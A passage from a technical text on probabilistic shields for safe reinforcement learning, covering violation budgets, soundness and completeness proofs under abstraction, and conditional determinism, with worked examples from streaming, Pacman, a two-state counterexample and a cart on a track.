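To limit the total risk, the shield needs to know how low the risk can still get from each point. Let β*(ξ, q) be the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve against the worst adversary, starting from abstract state ξ and automaton state q. If q is the violation state, the value is 1. Otherwise it satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors:

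β*(ξ, q) = min over actions a of max over distributions μ of Σ μ(ξ′) β*(ξ′, q′).

Here μ ranges over the set for ξ and a, the sum runs over the next abstract states ξ′, and q′ is the automaton state after reading the label of ξ′. The minimum stands for the agent's best action and the maximum for the adversary's worst reply. Several functions can satisfy the equation, and β* is the smallest.

In the streaming task with known probabilities, one can calculate the values backwards from the end of the run:

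| Steps left | Level 18 | Level 19 | Level 20 | Level 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 1 |

With one step left at level 20, "slow" has a risk of 0.4 and "fast" a risk of 0.8, so the lowest risk is 0.4. With two steps left at level 19, "slow" leads to level 20 with probability 0.4, and the lowest risk from there is 0.4, so the total risk is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. "Fast" would give 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

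In larger models the exact solution takes too long, so the usual shortcut is value iteration, which starts with 0 for every safe state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. If it stops early, its values underestimate the risk. After one round, level 20 with two steps left has the value 0.4 instead of 0.44. A shield that relied on this value might let the agent arrive there with an allowance of only 0.42. No action would then be permissible, because even the cautious choice needs 0.44.

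The construction therefore uses an inductive upper bound β. This is a function that equals 1 at violations and satisfies

min over a of max over μ of Σ μ(ξ′) β(ξ′, q′) ≤ β(ξ, q)

everywhere else. In words, each state has at least one action after which the expected value of β, even in the worst case, is no higher than before. In their 2025 paper, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues computed β with interval iteration, a variant of value iteration that approaches the true value from both sides and so controls the error. The shield can operate if β is at most p in the initial state. If no inductive upper bound meets that condition, not even β* does, and no policy can keep the risk within p.

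### Dividing the violation budget

The violation budget is the risk that a policy may still take. It first appeared in the 2025 paper as the "safety level". The shield stores it as a number y between 0 and 1, together with the automaton state. At the start of a run, y equals p.

In each step the agent chooses an action and also a budget for every possible next state. Write v(ξ′, q′) for the budget it assigns to abstract state ξ′ and automaton state q′. Two rules apply:

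- No next state may get less than its lower limit, so v(ξ′, q′) ≥ β(ξ′, q′).
- The worst-case expected next budget may not exceed the current one. For a single action a, this means max over μ of Σ μ(ξ′) v(ξ′, q′) ≤ y.

If the agent randomises over actions, the second rule applies to the average over its choices, with the worst case taken separately for each action. When the next state occurs, its assigned budget becomes the new y.

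Earlier methods also extended the state with a number that tracks safety, such as the cost accumulated so far, but past events determine that number. Here the agent chooses how to divide the permitted risk among possible futures, and it can learn to put the risk where it earns the most reward. The rule also fixes the weakness of shields that check one action at a time, because the budgets limit the risk of the whole run.

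The agent always has a permitted choice. Because β is inductive, some action keeps the expected value of β at or below β(ξ, q), which is at most y. The agent can take that action and give every next state its lower limit. The same argument then applies at the next state.

If p is 0, the shield becomes a worst-case shield. An expected next budget of 0 means that every possible next state has a budget of 0. The first rule allows this only if β is 0 in each of those states. With an exact β, the states where β is 0 correspond to the winning region in the safety game. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues noted in 2025 that their shield is then almost the same as that of Alshiekh and colleagues.

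### Two steps with numbers

Suppose that two steps of the streaming run remain, the danger level is 19 and the budget is 0.5, which is also the benchmark's limit for a whole run. The buffer is almost empty, so the agent would like to choose "fast". The danger level then becomes 20 with probability 0.8, stays at 19 with probability 0.1 and falls to 18 with probability 0.1. The budgets have to satisfy

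0.8 v(20) + 0.1 v(19) + 0.1 v(18) ≤ 0.5,

and v(20) has to be at least 0.4, while the other two may be 0.

Now suppose the danger level does rise to 20. In the last step, a violation has to receive a budget of 1, and every other outcome can receive 0. The expected next budget is therefore 0.4 for "slow" and 0.8 for "fast". If the agent chooses "fast" with probability λ, the rule requires 0.4 + 0.4λ ≤ v(20). How much freedom the agent has in the last step depends on how it divided the budget in the step before:

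| Division of the budget | v(20) | v(19) and v(18) | Highest permitted λ at level 20 | Violation probability with that λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible to level 20 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.5625 | 0.5 |
| Equal margin above each lower limit | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.464 |
| Lower limits only | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

The first row uses the whole budget. Its budget at level 20 is higher than the 0.5 the agent started with. This is correct because level 20 is the unlucky branch, and the agent can use the risk it saves on the other two branches there. No division of the budget lets the agent choose "fast" in both steps with certainty, because the risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which exceeds 0.5.

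The second row follows the rule in the 2026 implementation. The program adds the same margin m to every lower limit, capped at 1, because learning a separate budget for every next state would be unwieldy. It makes m as large as the budget allows. Here the expected next budget is 0.32 + m, so m is 0.18. Some of this margin is wasted, because levels 19 and 18 cannot lead to a violation in a single step. Using the same margin everywhere is safe, but it can reduce the reward. It also keeps learning manageable, since the algorithm only has to choose two actions and the probability of mixing them. If even a margin of 0 exceeds the budget, the program replaces the agent's proposal with a precomputed safe distribution, as a post-posed shield would.

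Uncertainty about the probabilities tightens these limits. If "fast" raises the danger level with a probability anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9, the adversary picks 0.9, since that leads more often to the state with the highest budget. Level 20 can then receive at most 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.556. In the last step the agent may choose "fast" with a probability of at most about 0.31, down from 0.5625. If the true value is 0.8, the resulting violation probability is about 0.42 rather than 0.5, because the agent did not know the true value.

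### Why the total risk stays within p

The proof follows the budget through a run of the concrete system. Let Y₀, Y₁, Y₂, … be the budgets at successive steps, with Y₀ = p.

The central claim is that the expected next budget never exceeds the current one. On the small model this is simply the shield's second rule, but the run takes place in the concrete system. Suppose the system is in concrete state s and the agent chooses action a. The next budget depends only on the next abstract state and the next automaton state. The label of the abstract state determines the automaton state, since merged states share their labels. One can therefore collect all concrete successors that have the same abstract state:

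Σ P(s, a, s′) v(α(s′), q′) = Σ P_α(α(s), a, ξ′) v(ξ′, q′) ≤ Yₜ.

The first sum runs over concrete states and the second over abstract states, and P_α denotes the quotient's transition probabilities. The two sums are equal because, for every concrete state s, P_α gives the correct total probability of moving from s into each abstract state. In a robust MDP, the adversary's choice in the concrete system corresponds to one of the distributions in the abstract set, so the shield's rule covers it by taking the worst case over that set. If the agent randomises, the inequality holds for the average over its choices.

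The proof also relies on a second fact, that the budget equals 1 at a violation, because β equals 1 there and no state may receive a budget below β. Everywhere else the budget is at least 0.

Together, these facts bound the probability of a violation by p. A gambler who starts with p euros, plays only fair or unfavourable games and never goes into debt has a chance of at most p of ever owning 1 euro. The same holds for the budget. If each run is stopped at its first violation or after n steps, whichever comes first, the expected budget at that time is at most p. It is also at least the probability of a violation within n steps, since every run with a violation contributes 1. So the probability of a violation within n steps is at most p. This holds for every n, so it also holds for runs that never end. A process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is called a supermartingale,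 and the bound on the expected budget at the stopping time follows from the optional stopping theorem.

In the streaming example, the budget starts at 0.5. With the division in the first row of the table, it becomes 0.625 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 0.5. After the last step, the budget is 1 in runs with a violation and 0 in all other runs, each with probability 0.5.

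The 2025 paper has an earlier version of the argument, which uses induction on the number of remaining steps. The chance of a violation within zero steps from a safe state is 0, which is no more than the budget. If the chance of a violation within n steps is at most the budget from every state, the chance within n + 1 steps is at most the expected next budget, which is at most the current one. The 2025 theorem covers finite MDPs with known probabilities and policies that depend only on the current state and budget. The paper's only claim about abstractions is that the definitions carry over to a quotient with all the safety-relevant information. The 2026 theorem explicitly includes the observation map and covers robust MDPs, infinite concrete state spaces and policies that use the whole history.

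Both theorems take the safety-relevant dynamics as given. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues called this a strong assumption in 2025, though most work on shielding makes it. If the true probabilities lie outside the sets, the inequality for the expected budget can fail, and then the bound can fail too.

The abstract sets may be larger than necessary, because soundness only requires each concrete distribution, after mapping, to lie in the abstract set. This is the probabilistic counterpart of the inclusion that worst-case abstractions must satisfy. An engineer could therefore merge danger levels 19 and 20 by letting the probability of a violation under "fast" range from 0 to 0.8. The shield would then treat level 19 as equally dangerous as level 20, and the agent would lose many safe options. Requiring the sets to be equal avoids this extra caution.

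### Using details that the shield ignores

The proof makes no assumption about how many concrete histories fit one abstract history. The sum over concrete successors may contain one term or many, so soundness does not depend on conditional determinism.

A permitted policy may therefore use any detail of the concrete state, including those that the observation map discards. At danger level 20 with one step left and a budget of 0.625, the agent may choose "fast" with probability 0.5625 if the buffer is empty and always choose "slow" if the buffer is comfortably full. The risk is 0.625 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so the average cannot exceed 0.625 however often each case occurs. The shield does not need to know the buffer level, because it checks the agent's distribution over actions separately each time.

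Pacman can use the coins in the same way. An agent that reads them can decide when a risk is worth taking, but the coins don't affect the ghost, so the agent cannot raise the real risk of a move from the model's 1% to 5%. In the failed merge of danger levels 19 and 20, the discarded detail does predict the violation, so an agent that reads it can make the real risk higher than the model's figure.

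The budgets themselves do not limit the guarantee to an artificial system, because the agent and the shield together act as an ordinary randomised, history-dependent policy of the concrete system. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this policy is the same for every adversary, since the adversary responds only to concrete states and actions, not to the shield's memory.

### What the quotient does not preserve

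The definition of the quotient leaves out rewards. In the streaming task, the agent loses a point when the buffer is empty but not when it is full, yet both cases can have the same abstract state. The quotient therefore cannot be used to find the policy that earns the most reward. It cannot even be used to compute the expected reward of a policy whose actions do not depend on the buffer, because the buffer still determines when the agent loses points.

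Most work on abstraction in reinforcement learning aims to preserve the optimal value, which needs a stricter condition. The definition of bisimulation in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) requires merged states to have equal immediate rewards for every action, in addition to equal totals. With equal rewards, the small model also preserves the optimal value, which is why *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) counts bisimulation among the strictest forms of state abstraction. In the streaming task, requiring equal rewards would undo the whole reduction. An empty buffer would need its own group because of its reward. Level 1 would need one because the buffer can become empty in the next step, then level 2 because it can fall to level 1, and so on through all 20 levels. In Pacman, the small model would have to keep the coins for the same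 reason.

Rewards can also be controlled without requiring equality. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) defines a class of abstractions for hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent plans on a coarse model and learns separate policies to carry out the coarse steps. The class includes every MDP homomorphism and every bisimulation, as well as some abstractions that correspond to neither.

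The shield avoids the issue by using the quotient only to compute β and limit the agent's choices, while the agent learns about rewards in the full environment. In Pacman, the learning algorithm therefore never has to learn from experience how dangerous the ghost is.

The details that the quotient can drop depend on the labels, so a merge that is exact for one safety property can fail for another. If the streaming task also required that the buffer never run empty, empty and non-empty buffers would have different labels. The same chain of splits would then separate all 20 buffer levels, and the shield would need the full 44,440 states.

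## Proof and counterexample: when an abstract history fits several concrete ones

A sound shield can still rule out the best safe policies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) prove that their shield keeps these policies available, but the proof assumes conditional determinism. An example with two merged states shows that, without this condition, a sound shield on an exact quotient can reduce the agent's reward to half of what it could safely earn.

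### Conditional determinism

An environment is conditionally deterministic with respect to an observation map α if every abstract history ξ₀a₀ξ₁a₁…ξₜ that begins with the abstract initial state fits at most one concrete history. A concrete history s₀a₀s₁a₁…sₜ fits if it

1. starts in the environment's fixed initial state;
2. has the same actions and, at every step i, the right abstract state, α(sᵢ) = ξᵢ;
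3. has positive probability under some adversary, which in an ordinary MDP just means that it can happen.

The condition is about histories, so an abstract state can stand for many concrete ones. In Pacman, for example, one abstract state stands for many arrangements of coins. The condition requires that the route to that state leave only one arrangement possible.

One can check the condition one step at a time. It fails if an action in some reachable concrete state can lead to two different concrete states that α merges, because the two resulting concrete histories then have the same abstract history. If this never happens, each abstract history determines the concrete one, because the initial state is fixed and, at each step, the current concrete state, the action and the next abstract state determine the next concrete state. In a robust MDP, the condition fails even if the two merged states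 are possible only under different distributions in the uncertainty set.

Conditional determinism is distinct from determinism in the environment, the policy or the automaton that detects violations. In a deterministic environment, the initial state and the actions fix the entire run, so the condition holds even for a map that merges all states into one. A random environment can also satisfy the condition if the abstract history records the outcome of each random event. The definition does not involve the policy. The policy may choose actions at random, since the history includes the actions taken, and a deterministic policy does not guarantee the condition if the environment changes a hidden detail at random. The automaton is always deterministic, but this only means that a sequence of labels leads to a single automaton state.

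The condition can fail even when the abstract model is deterministic. In the original version of the media streaming task, safety depends only on a counter of "fast" actions, which may not exceed 50 in 100 steps. A map that kept only the counter would produce a deterministic abstract model, because the counter goes up exactly when the agent chooses "fast". The condition would still fail, because the buffer in the full system would fill and empty at random.

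### Pacman and the alternative streaming task

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not say which of their benchmarks satisfy the condition, but their descriptions give enough detail to work it out. In Pacman, a coin disappears when and only when Pacman enters its cell. The abstract history lists every cell Pacman has entered, so it determines which coins remain, provided that every episode starts with the same coins. The ghost moves randomly, but the condition still holds because the abstract history includes the ghost's positions. The condition also holds in the slippery variant, in which the game replaces the requested action with another one 10% of the time. If the request is to go left but Pacman goes up, the history records both the request and the actual move, so it still determines that the coin in the upper cell disappeared.

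The alternative streaming task with the danger level fails the test because its map drops the buffer level. Suppose a run starts with a half-full buffer, the agent chooses "fast", and the danger level rises from 0 to 1. In the same step the buffer may have gained a packet, lost one or stayed the same, so three concrete histories fit this abstract history. After two steps there can be nine, and after five there can be 243. The quotient is still exact and the soundness theorem still applies, but the completeness theorem does not.

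### How the completeness proof uses the condition

The proof takes any safe policy π of the concrete system and constructs a permitted policy that behaves the same way. For a concrete history h, let V(h) be the worst-case probability that π violates the property if it continues from h. At the start of the run, V is at most p because π is safe.

The construction uses these risks as budgets. The agent chooses its actions exactly as π does. After history h and action a, it gives each possible next abstract state ξ′ the budget V(has′), where s′ is the concrete state corresponding to ξ′. If the shield uses the exact lowest risk β*, these budgets satisfy both of its rules. No budget is below its lower limit, because π cannot have a smaller risk than the best policy. The worst-case expected next budget is no larger than the current one, because V(h) is already the worst-case risk of continuing with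 π.

The phrase "the concrete state behind ξ′" relies on conditional determinism. The shield attaches budgets to abstract states, whereas V depends on the concrete state. If the same action can lead to two concrete states with the same abstract state, π may take more risk in one than in the other. V then has two values, but the shield accepts only one budget for both states. If the budget is set to the larger value, the expected next budget may exceed what the agent has. If it is set to the smaller value, the shield will stop π in the state where π takes more risk.

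The agent sees the concrete state as soon as it arrives, but it has to fix the budget one step earlier, when it can distinguish the possible outcomes only by their abstract states.

### The cost of an inexact bound

In practice, the shield uses an upper bound β instead of β*. Let d be the largest difference between the two, and let b be the value of β at the start of the run. The budgets V(has′) may now fall below β by up to d, so the proof adds d to each of them, capping the result at 1. At the start of the run, following π can then require a budget of p + d, although only p is available.

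The proof covers the shortfall by mixing two policies. At the first decision, the agent commits to π with probability 1 − ε and otherwise to a cautious policy that needs only the budget b. The average is exactly p if

(1 − ε)(p + d) + εb = p, which gives ε = d / (d + p − b).

With p = 0.1, b = 0.01 and d = 0.01, the error ε is 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1. A direct check of the budget gives 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. The permitted policy behaves exactly like π in at least 90% of runs, so the total variation distance between the two distributions over runs is at most 0.1. The probability of any event therefore differs by at most 0.1.

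It follows that if the total reward of a run lies between −B and B, the permitted policy's return is at most 2Bε lower than π's. If each reward lies between −Z and Z and rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the loss is at most 2Zε / (1 − γ). For Z = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 20, while returns can range from −100 to 100. The proof depends on the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, so in Pacman, where a run can yield between 0 and 28 coins, an error of 0.1 reduces the return by at most 2.8 coins.

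Extra rounds of computation make d smaller. At d = 0.001, the error in the example drops to about 0.011. However, the bound guarantees little if the task puts b very close to p. With p − b = 0.001 and d = 0.01, the error is about 0.91. If β is exact, the error is 0 and the shield is complete.

The 2025 paper by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proves, for finite MDPs, that the best policy under an exact shield is also the best safe policy. For an inexact shield, it proves that the return approaches the optimum as β approaches β*, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below p, but it gives no rate of convergence. On a quotient, the optimality result needs an additional condition, which the 2026 paper states. The 2025 theorem involves no observation map, so the condition holds trivially there.

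### A safe policy that the shield forbids

A made-up example with two merged states is enough to show the loss. The initial state leads to s₁ or s₂, each with probability 0.5, and the map merges both into one abstract state m. The agent then takes one action and the run ends:

| State | Action | Probability of a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Risky | 0.2 | 1 |
| s₂ | Risky | 0.2 | 0 |
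| s₁ or s₂ | Safe | 0 | 0 |

The quotient is exact because the two states differ only in their rewards. Let p, the limit on the violation probability, be 0.1. The obvious policy plays "risky" in s₁ and "safe" in s₂. Its violation probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is just within the limit, and its average reward is 0.5.

The shield does not permit it. The abstract state after the first step is always m, so m can receive a budget of at most 0.1. Playing "risky" with probability λ requires a budget of 0.2λ, so λ can be at most 0.5 in both s₁ and s₂. The agent does best by playing "risky" half the time in s₁ and never in s₂, which earns 0.25. The real risk of this policy is only 0.05. The other half of the budget goes to s₂, where the agent has no use for it. Randomising the budget doesn't help. If m receives 0.2 half the time and 0 otherwise, the agent plays "risky" in s₁ when the budget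 is 0.2 and again earns 0.25.

If the map distinguishes s₁ from s₂, the agent can give s₁ a budget of 0.2 and s₂ a budget of 0. The average is still 0.1, but "risky" is now fully permitted in s₁, and the return is back to 0.5.

How much the merged state costs depends on the limit:

| Limit p | Best safe return | Best return under the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
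| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The loss can be much larger than half. Suppose the initial state leads to ten merged states with equal probability, only one of them rewards "risky", and the limit p is 0.02. Playing "risky" in that state alone is safe and earns 0.1. Under the shield, the agent may play it there with probability at most 0.1, which earns 0.01. With k merged states and p = 0.2/k, the agent can earn at most 1/k of the return that is safely achievable without the shield, so no general theorem can guarantee a fixed fraction of that return.

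The same thing happens in the alternative streaming task. Suppose the danger level is 19, two steps remain, the buffer holds one packet and the remaining budget is 0.25. The agent chooses "slow", which raises the danger level to 20 with probability 0.4, so level 20 can receive a budget of 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625. In the last step the shield then permits "fast" with a probability of at most 0.5625, whatever the buffer level. If the buffer changes independently of the danger level, it is empty by then with probability 0.63, and the agent would choose "fast" only in that case. The shield therefore forbids a policy that always chooses "slow" when there are packets left and chooses "fast" with probability 0.89 when there are none, even though the policy's overall risk would still be 0.25. The loss over a full run of 100 steps is harder to estimate, and the theorem does not bound it.

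### Averaging over concrete histories

The forbidden policy is safe, so one might expect the quotient to provide some way of proving this. For an ordinary MDP there is one. Take a concrete policy π and an abstract history ĥ. Several concrete histories h may lie behind ĥ, and π may act differently after each. The averaged policy weights them by how likely they are:

π̄(a | ĥ) = Σ P(h | ĥ) π(a | h).

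Here P(h | ĥ) is the probability, under π, that the concrete history is h given that the abstract history is ĥ. In the two-state example, π̄ plays "risky" in m with probability 0.5.

In an exact quotient, π̄ has the same violation probability as π does in the concrete system. The proof is by induction on the length of the abstract history. Suppose ĥ has the same probability in both systems. The probability that π reaches ĥ and then takes action a is the sum of P(h)π(a | h) over the concrete histories h that map to ĥ, which equals P(ĥ)π̄(a | ĥ) by the definition of the average. These concrete histories all end in the same abstract state, so after a each leads to the next abstract state ξ′ with the same probability. The extended abstract history ĥaξ′ therefore also has the same probability in both systems. Since whether an abstract history contains a violation depends only on its labels, the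 violation probabilities are equal too.

The shield permits the averaged policy π̄, which differs from π. In the example, π̄ also plays "risky" half the time in s₂, where doing so gains nothing, and earns 0.25. Averaging proves that π is safe, but an agent under the shield still cannot use π.

Computing the average also requires information that the quotient omits, because the weights P(h | ĥ) depend on how often the concrete system reaches s₁ rather than s₂. If the initial state led to s₁ with probability 0.9, the quotient would be the same, but playing "risky" only in s₁ would now violate the property with probability 0.18. A shield that approved this policy from the quotient alone would be unsafe in this second system.

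Handling budgets better would not solve the problem. A third system with the same quotient always leads to s₁, where a safe policy can play "risky" with probability at most 0.5. Any shield that uses only the quotient and must be safe in every system that fits it must therefore keep to this limit, which caps the return in the original system at 0.25. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues justify their condition in the same way. They argue that an optimal policy may behave differently in concrete states with the same abstract history, and that certifying it may be impossible without knowing more about the concrete dynamics. If the condition holds, a single concrete history has weight 1, so π̄ equals π and nobody needs to compute weights.

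Averaging has a further problem in a robust MDP, because the adversary sees the concrete history and can influence the weights. Suppose the adversary may choose any probability between 0.3 and 0.7 for s₁. The abstract model does not show this uncertainty, since m follows with probability 1 whatever the adversary chooses. But the averaged probability of "risky" now ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on that choice, and the worst-case risk of the policy is 0.14. No single averaged policy matches π against every adversary.

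Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they average over the shield's memory, which the adversary cannot see. The adversary does see the coins or the buffer level, and may control them.

### When no risk is allowed

The first row of the table for the two-state example shows no loss, and this is true in general. When p is 0, a shield that uses β* permits every safe policy, with or without conditional determinism.

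Let π be a policy that never violates the property. Then V(h) is 0 after every history that can occur under π, because a positive risk after any of them would make the total risk positive. Several concrete states may still share the next abstract state, but they all need a budget of 0. The lower limit β* is also 0 there, since the lowest achievable risk cannot exceed the risk of π. The agent can therefore give a budget of 0 to every abstract state that can come next and choose its actions as π does. The argument does not involve any weights, so it also works against an adversary.

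The 2026 theorem does not cover this case. It assumes b < p, which is impossible if p is 0, and there is no spare budget for the mixture with a cautious policy. The bound β also has to be exact. If it were 0.001 in a state from which the agent can avoid every violation, that state could not receive a budget of 0, and the shield would block the agent from entering it. An exact bound is easy to get here because whether the lowest risk is 0 depends only on which transitions are possible. The elimination procedure for safety games determines this without rounding.

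Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, find the same difference between zero and positive risk limits without any abstraction. Their shields take the history and the agent's proposed distribution over actions, and return the distribution to use. If the risk limit is 0, the classical shield makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state MDP in which no shield can do both.

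The proof uses a run that goes left or right with probability 0.5 each. On either side, the agent chooses between a harmless action and one that always ends badly. The probability of ending badly may not exceed 0.5, so a policy may take the bad action on one side but not on both. When the run has gone left and the agent proposes the bad action, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. Allowing the bad action on both sides permits an unsafe policy, while blocking it on either side interferes with a safe one.

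This is compatible with the completeness theorem, although it seems to contradict it, because the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues requires the agent to assign budgets before the run branches, for example 1 to the left and 0 to the right. The agent therefore also commits to a budget for the branch that the run will not take. In the two-state counterexample, the agent cannot assign separate budgets because the abstraction gives both branches the same name.

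If the agent declares no budgets, the designer has to divide the risk in advance. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if permitting any further policy would make it unsafe, and they prove that every MDP has one. In the example, a saturated shield might allow the bad action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. Other divisions give other saturated shields, none of which permits every policy that another permits. Heck and colleagues leave shields on a quotient to future work and expect the relationship between the quotient and the full model to need careful treatment.

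### Refining the map or adding memory

The direct way to recover the lost policies is to make the map finer, as in the two-state example. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) defines one map as finer than a second if the second merges every pair of states that the first merges. Refinement always preserves conditional determinism, because the finer abstract history determines the coarser one, which already determines the concrete history.

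An exact quotient may stop being exact when a new distinction is added, because states in the same group can differ in their probabilities of reaching the new groups. In the alternative streaming task, separating an empty buffer from a non-empty one would again cause repeated splits until all 44,440 states were separate.

A coarser map could keep only the remainder when the buffer level is divided by three. The level changes by at most one per step, so a rise, a fall and no change give three different remainders, and one can reconstruct every later level from the starting level and the remainders. This map satisfies conditional determinism with 6,666 abstract states. However, its quotient is not exact, because an empty buffer and a buffer with three packets both have remainder 0, but only the second can lose a packet. An engineer would have to replace the probabilities with sets that cover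 both cases, which would make the shield more cautious.

| Map for the alternative streaming task | Abstract states | Exact quotient | Conditional determinism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger level, time | 2,222 | Yes | No |
| Danger level, time, remainder of the buffer level | 6,666 | No | Yes |
| Danger level, time, buffer level | 44,440 | Yes | Yes |

A model can use memory instead of a finer map if the history contains the information that the current abstract state leaves out. Vereecken and colleagues give an example with five states and no randomness. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b, and the map merges 2a and 2b. Action a then leads from state 2a to state 3, but from state 2b to state 4. The merged state has no single correct set of transition probabilities, because the effect of a depends on the previous action. A model that remembers the previous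 action is accurate.

The environment in this example is deterministic, so it satisfies conditional determinism, but the quotient is not exact. Remembering the previous action makes it exact. The streaming task has an exact quotient but violates conditional determinism. That condition already takes the whole abstract history into account, so memory does not help and the shield has to observe something new. The same is true of the two-state counterexample, where every run has the same abstract history up to the agent's choice.

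Memory also lets a shield that observes every state account for the risk the agent has already taken. In one small grid world tested by Heck and colleagues, with a limit of 0.1, a shield with memory allowed 20.2% of an agent's choices, compared with 2.0% for a memoryless one. In a power management task, the memoryless shield sometimes allowed more because it needed less data to decide about each state.

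The remaining option is to keep the coarse map and accept a lower return, which does not reduce safety. This can be reasonable if a finer model would be too large to solve. The more the agent's reward depends on the details the map discards, the more return it loses. Pacman's reward comes entirely from coins, which the map leaves out, but the history makes up for the omission.

### When the reward does not depend on the hidden details

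If rewards depend only on the abstract state and the action, the exact shield does not lower the best safe return in an ordinary MDP, even without conditional determinism. The shield permits the averaged policy π̄, which has the same expected return as π because both produce the same abstract histories with the same probabilities. The agent still cannot reproduce every safe policy, so a shield can preserve the optimum without being complete.

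This applies to block MDPs, in which the agent receives detailed observations, such as camera images, but a small set of underlying states governs what happens. Each underlying state generates its observations at random, and no observation can come from two different underlying states. If safety depends only on the underlying state, the map from observations to underlying states gives an exact quotient. Conditional determinism fails if an underlying state can generate two different observations. But the difference between them is noise, and in the usual definition it affects neither later states nor rewards, so the agent loses no return if the shield rules out policies that depend on it. This assumes that the map is known. If the agent has to infer the underlying state from its sensors, the shield can act on the wrong one.

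In *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022) study history abstractions for environments in which the latest observation is not enough to predict what comes next. These abstractions map whole histories to a finite set of states. Two histories may share a state only if, for every action, both give the same probabilities for the next observation and reward. The new states form an ordinary MDP, and a policy within ε of the best return there is also within ε of the best return in the original environment. Ronca and colleagues base this guarantee on a 2016 theorem by Marcus Hutter, whose own abstractions need not preserve the probabilities of observations.

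Their condition allows many histories to end in the same abstract state with nothing to tell them apart, which conditional determinism forbids. This is possible because the merged histories have the same prospects of reward. But the small model of Pacman would then have to keep the coins, as it would under bisimulation with equal rewards. A safety quotient can drop the coins, and conditional determinism ensures that the agent can still allocate its risk according to where they are.

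## Proofs with error terms: abstractions that are only approximately right

An exact quotient is easy to find in a game like Pacman, where deleting the coins doesn't change the probabilities of the ghost's moves. Physical systems rarely have one, because the quotient requires every point in a grid cell to have the same chance of reaching the next cell, and a vehicle's chance usually depends on where in the cell it is.

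A cart sits on a track two metres long. Its position x lies between 0 and 2, and it falls off if it passes either end. In each step the agent pushes it half a metre to the left or right, and wind moves it by up to another half-metre in either direction, with all shifts equally likely. A push to the right thus leaves the cart somewhere between x and x + 1. If the abstract states are the two halves of the track, this push takes a cart at 0.1 into the right half with probability 0.1, and a cart at 0.9 with probability 0.9. A finer grid reduces such differences but never removes them.

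An engineer can handle the differences inside the model by giving each transition a range of probabilities. Alternatively, the engineer can give each transition a single probability and add an error term to the final result.

### Intervals that cover a whole cell

An interval MDP is a robust MDP with a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability. If these bounds hold at every point in a cell, the set of allowed distributions contains the true one. The soundness proof for violation budgets requires only this containment.

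Suppose the cart's track has three equal cells. The middle cell runs from 2/3 to 4/3, and a push to the right from there has these probabilities:

| Next place | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Middle cell | 0 | 2/3 |
| Right cell | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Off the track | 0 | 1/3 |

The values for a push to the left are the mirror image of these. In the outer cells, a push towards the centre is harmless in itself, but it leads to the middle cell with probability up to 2/3.

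An agent never loses the real cart if it pushes right in the left half and left in the right half. In the interval model, however, both pushes from the middle cell carry a risk of up to 1/3. Against the worst adversary, even the best policy loses the cart within ten steps with probability 0.90 from the middle cell and 0.86 from an outer one. If the limit is 0.05, every action in every cell looks unsafe.

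Two cells would have been better than three. With a boundary at the centre, each cell has one push that never makes the cart fall, so the same worst-case calculation gives a risk of 0. Halving each of the three cells also puts a boundary at the centre and has the same effect.

Some of the pessimism arises because the intervals limit the probability of each destination separately. The worst case above gives probability 1/3 each to falling off, staying in the middle cell and reaching the right cell, but no point in the middle cell has this distribution. Wherever a push to the right could lose the cart, the probability of reaching the right cell is 2/3. Excluding these impossible combinations would lower the 0.90 to 0.82.

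Interval models can allow transition distributions that the real system cannot produce, and Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, look for models that exclude them. A common way to compute the intervals is to divide the possible noise values into pieces and work out, for each piece, the region that can be reached from anywhere in the starting cell. The lower limit for a target cell is the total probability of the pieces whose region lies entirely inside it, and the upper limit is the total probability of the pieces whose region touches it. In their example, five noise pieces have probability 1/5 each. The first leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6. No region fits inside a single cell, so every lower limit is 0, and the model allows a distribution that gives cells 5 and 6 probability 0. In the real system,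 their combined probability is at least 1/5, because the fifth piece always leads to one of them.

Their set-valued MDP keeps this information. Each noise piece has a fixed probability, and the adversary chooses only which reachable cell occurs. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same grid and noise pieces, this model never allows a distribution that the interval MDP excludes, even if the interval MDP has extra limits for groups of cells. The set-valued MDP needs more memory because it stores the reachable cells for every noise piece, but computing a policy does not require linear programming.

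### A shield for unknown dynamics

The cart's intervals follow from known physics. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, compute intervals from data instead. They make four assumptions:

- The next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise.
- The noise has known bounds and a known distribution.
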